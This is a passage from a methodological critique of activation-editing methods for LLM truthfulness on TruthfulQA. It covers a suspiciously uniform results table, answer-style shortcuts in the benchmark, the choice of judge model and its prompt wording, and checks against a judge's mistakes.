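| DeepSeek-7B | 76.43 → 70.03 | 0.916 | 39.95 → 24.52 | 0.614 |

On each benchmark, the edited score is the same fraction of the unedited score in all three models. The calibration error on Math-MC also rises to about 3.77 times its unedited value in all three. Separate measurements on three models would rarely agree this closely, so the figures may not come from separate runs. Until someone repeats the experiment, the table is weak evidence of how much a head edit reduces accuracy on a new task.

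The selection rule would also have disadvantaged the head edit, because the researchers chose its strength to minimize calibration error on validation data, not to maximize accuracy. A second possible reason is that 48 heads were too few for this target. In DeepSeek-7B, the researchers trained a separate probe on each of the 960 heads to predict how far the model's answer probabilities were from the correct ones. The top 48 heads held only 16% of the total predictive signal, and reaching 80% took 526 heads. A value of K tuned for truthfulness may therefore work poorly for general correctness.

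### TruthfulQA as a changing benchmark

Careful splits don't help if a model can score well on the benchmark for the wrong reasons. The shortcuts in TruthfulQA's answer choices occur throughout the benchmark, so a direction fitted to them on the training half would also score well on the test half.

LoFiT's offsets hint at this problem. Yin and colleagues projected some of the trained offsets onto the model's vocabulary to see which words they promoted. One offset trained on TruthfulQA promoted "actual" and "Actually", and another promoted "except", "rare" and "rarely". Such words are common in answers that correct a misconception, so the edit may partly work by making that style more likely. LoFiT can also change the facts in an answer. When asked who directed *Return of the Jedi*, Llama 2-7B named George Lucas both unedited and with Inference-Time Intervention, but it correctly named Richard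 Marquand with LoFiT.

The pairs of similar answers in the 2025 revision provide a partial check. If an edit tuned on the original answers gains much less on the revised pairs, its original gain probably came partly from wording. The comparison has to allow for guessing, which scores 50% on the revised pairs but only 20 to 25% on MC1 with four or five options. Another check is to train a classifier on the reference answers without the questions. If it separates true from false answers almost as well as the head probes do, the probes may be detecting style.

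The judges have changed too, from the original GPT-3 models to GPT-4 and, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, two fine-tuned Llama 2 models. A strength that scores best with one judge may not score best with another.

The judge's instructions also matter. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate informativeness and told it to count "I have no comment" as uninformative "if the question is unanswerable, i.e. you know the answer", a condition that contradicts itself. The examples that follow make the intended meaning clear, but the score for evasive answers still depends on how GPT-4 interpreted the condition.

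A score that works on ordinary text can also become less reliable after an edit. Gupta and Gupta scored answers by checking whether they contained the expected words, and compared this word check with a judge model. The two methods agreed on about 73% of answers from models without an activation edit but only 58% of answers from edited models, often because an edited model mentioned an answer without committing to it. One of the researchers labelled 100 answers, including 20 from edited models, without seeing either method's verdict. On those 20, the judge agreed with the human labels 95% of the time, and the word check agreed with them 75% of the time.

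Gupta and Gupta also tried four versions of the judge's instructions. Agreement with the word check was highest for the first version and lowest for the last. They reported the last version, along with the results for the other three, rather than choosing the one that made their method look best.

A search over 25 settings can also select for a judge's mistakes, since settings that produce answers the judge overrates will tend to win. To guard against this, the researcher can tune with one judge, score the final test with another, and have people label a sample of edited answers. The paper should name the exact judge and the version of TruthfulQA. Publishing the generated answers lets other researchers rescore them when the judge is no longer available.
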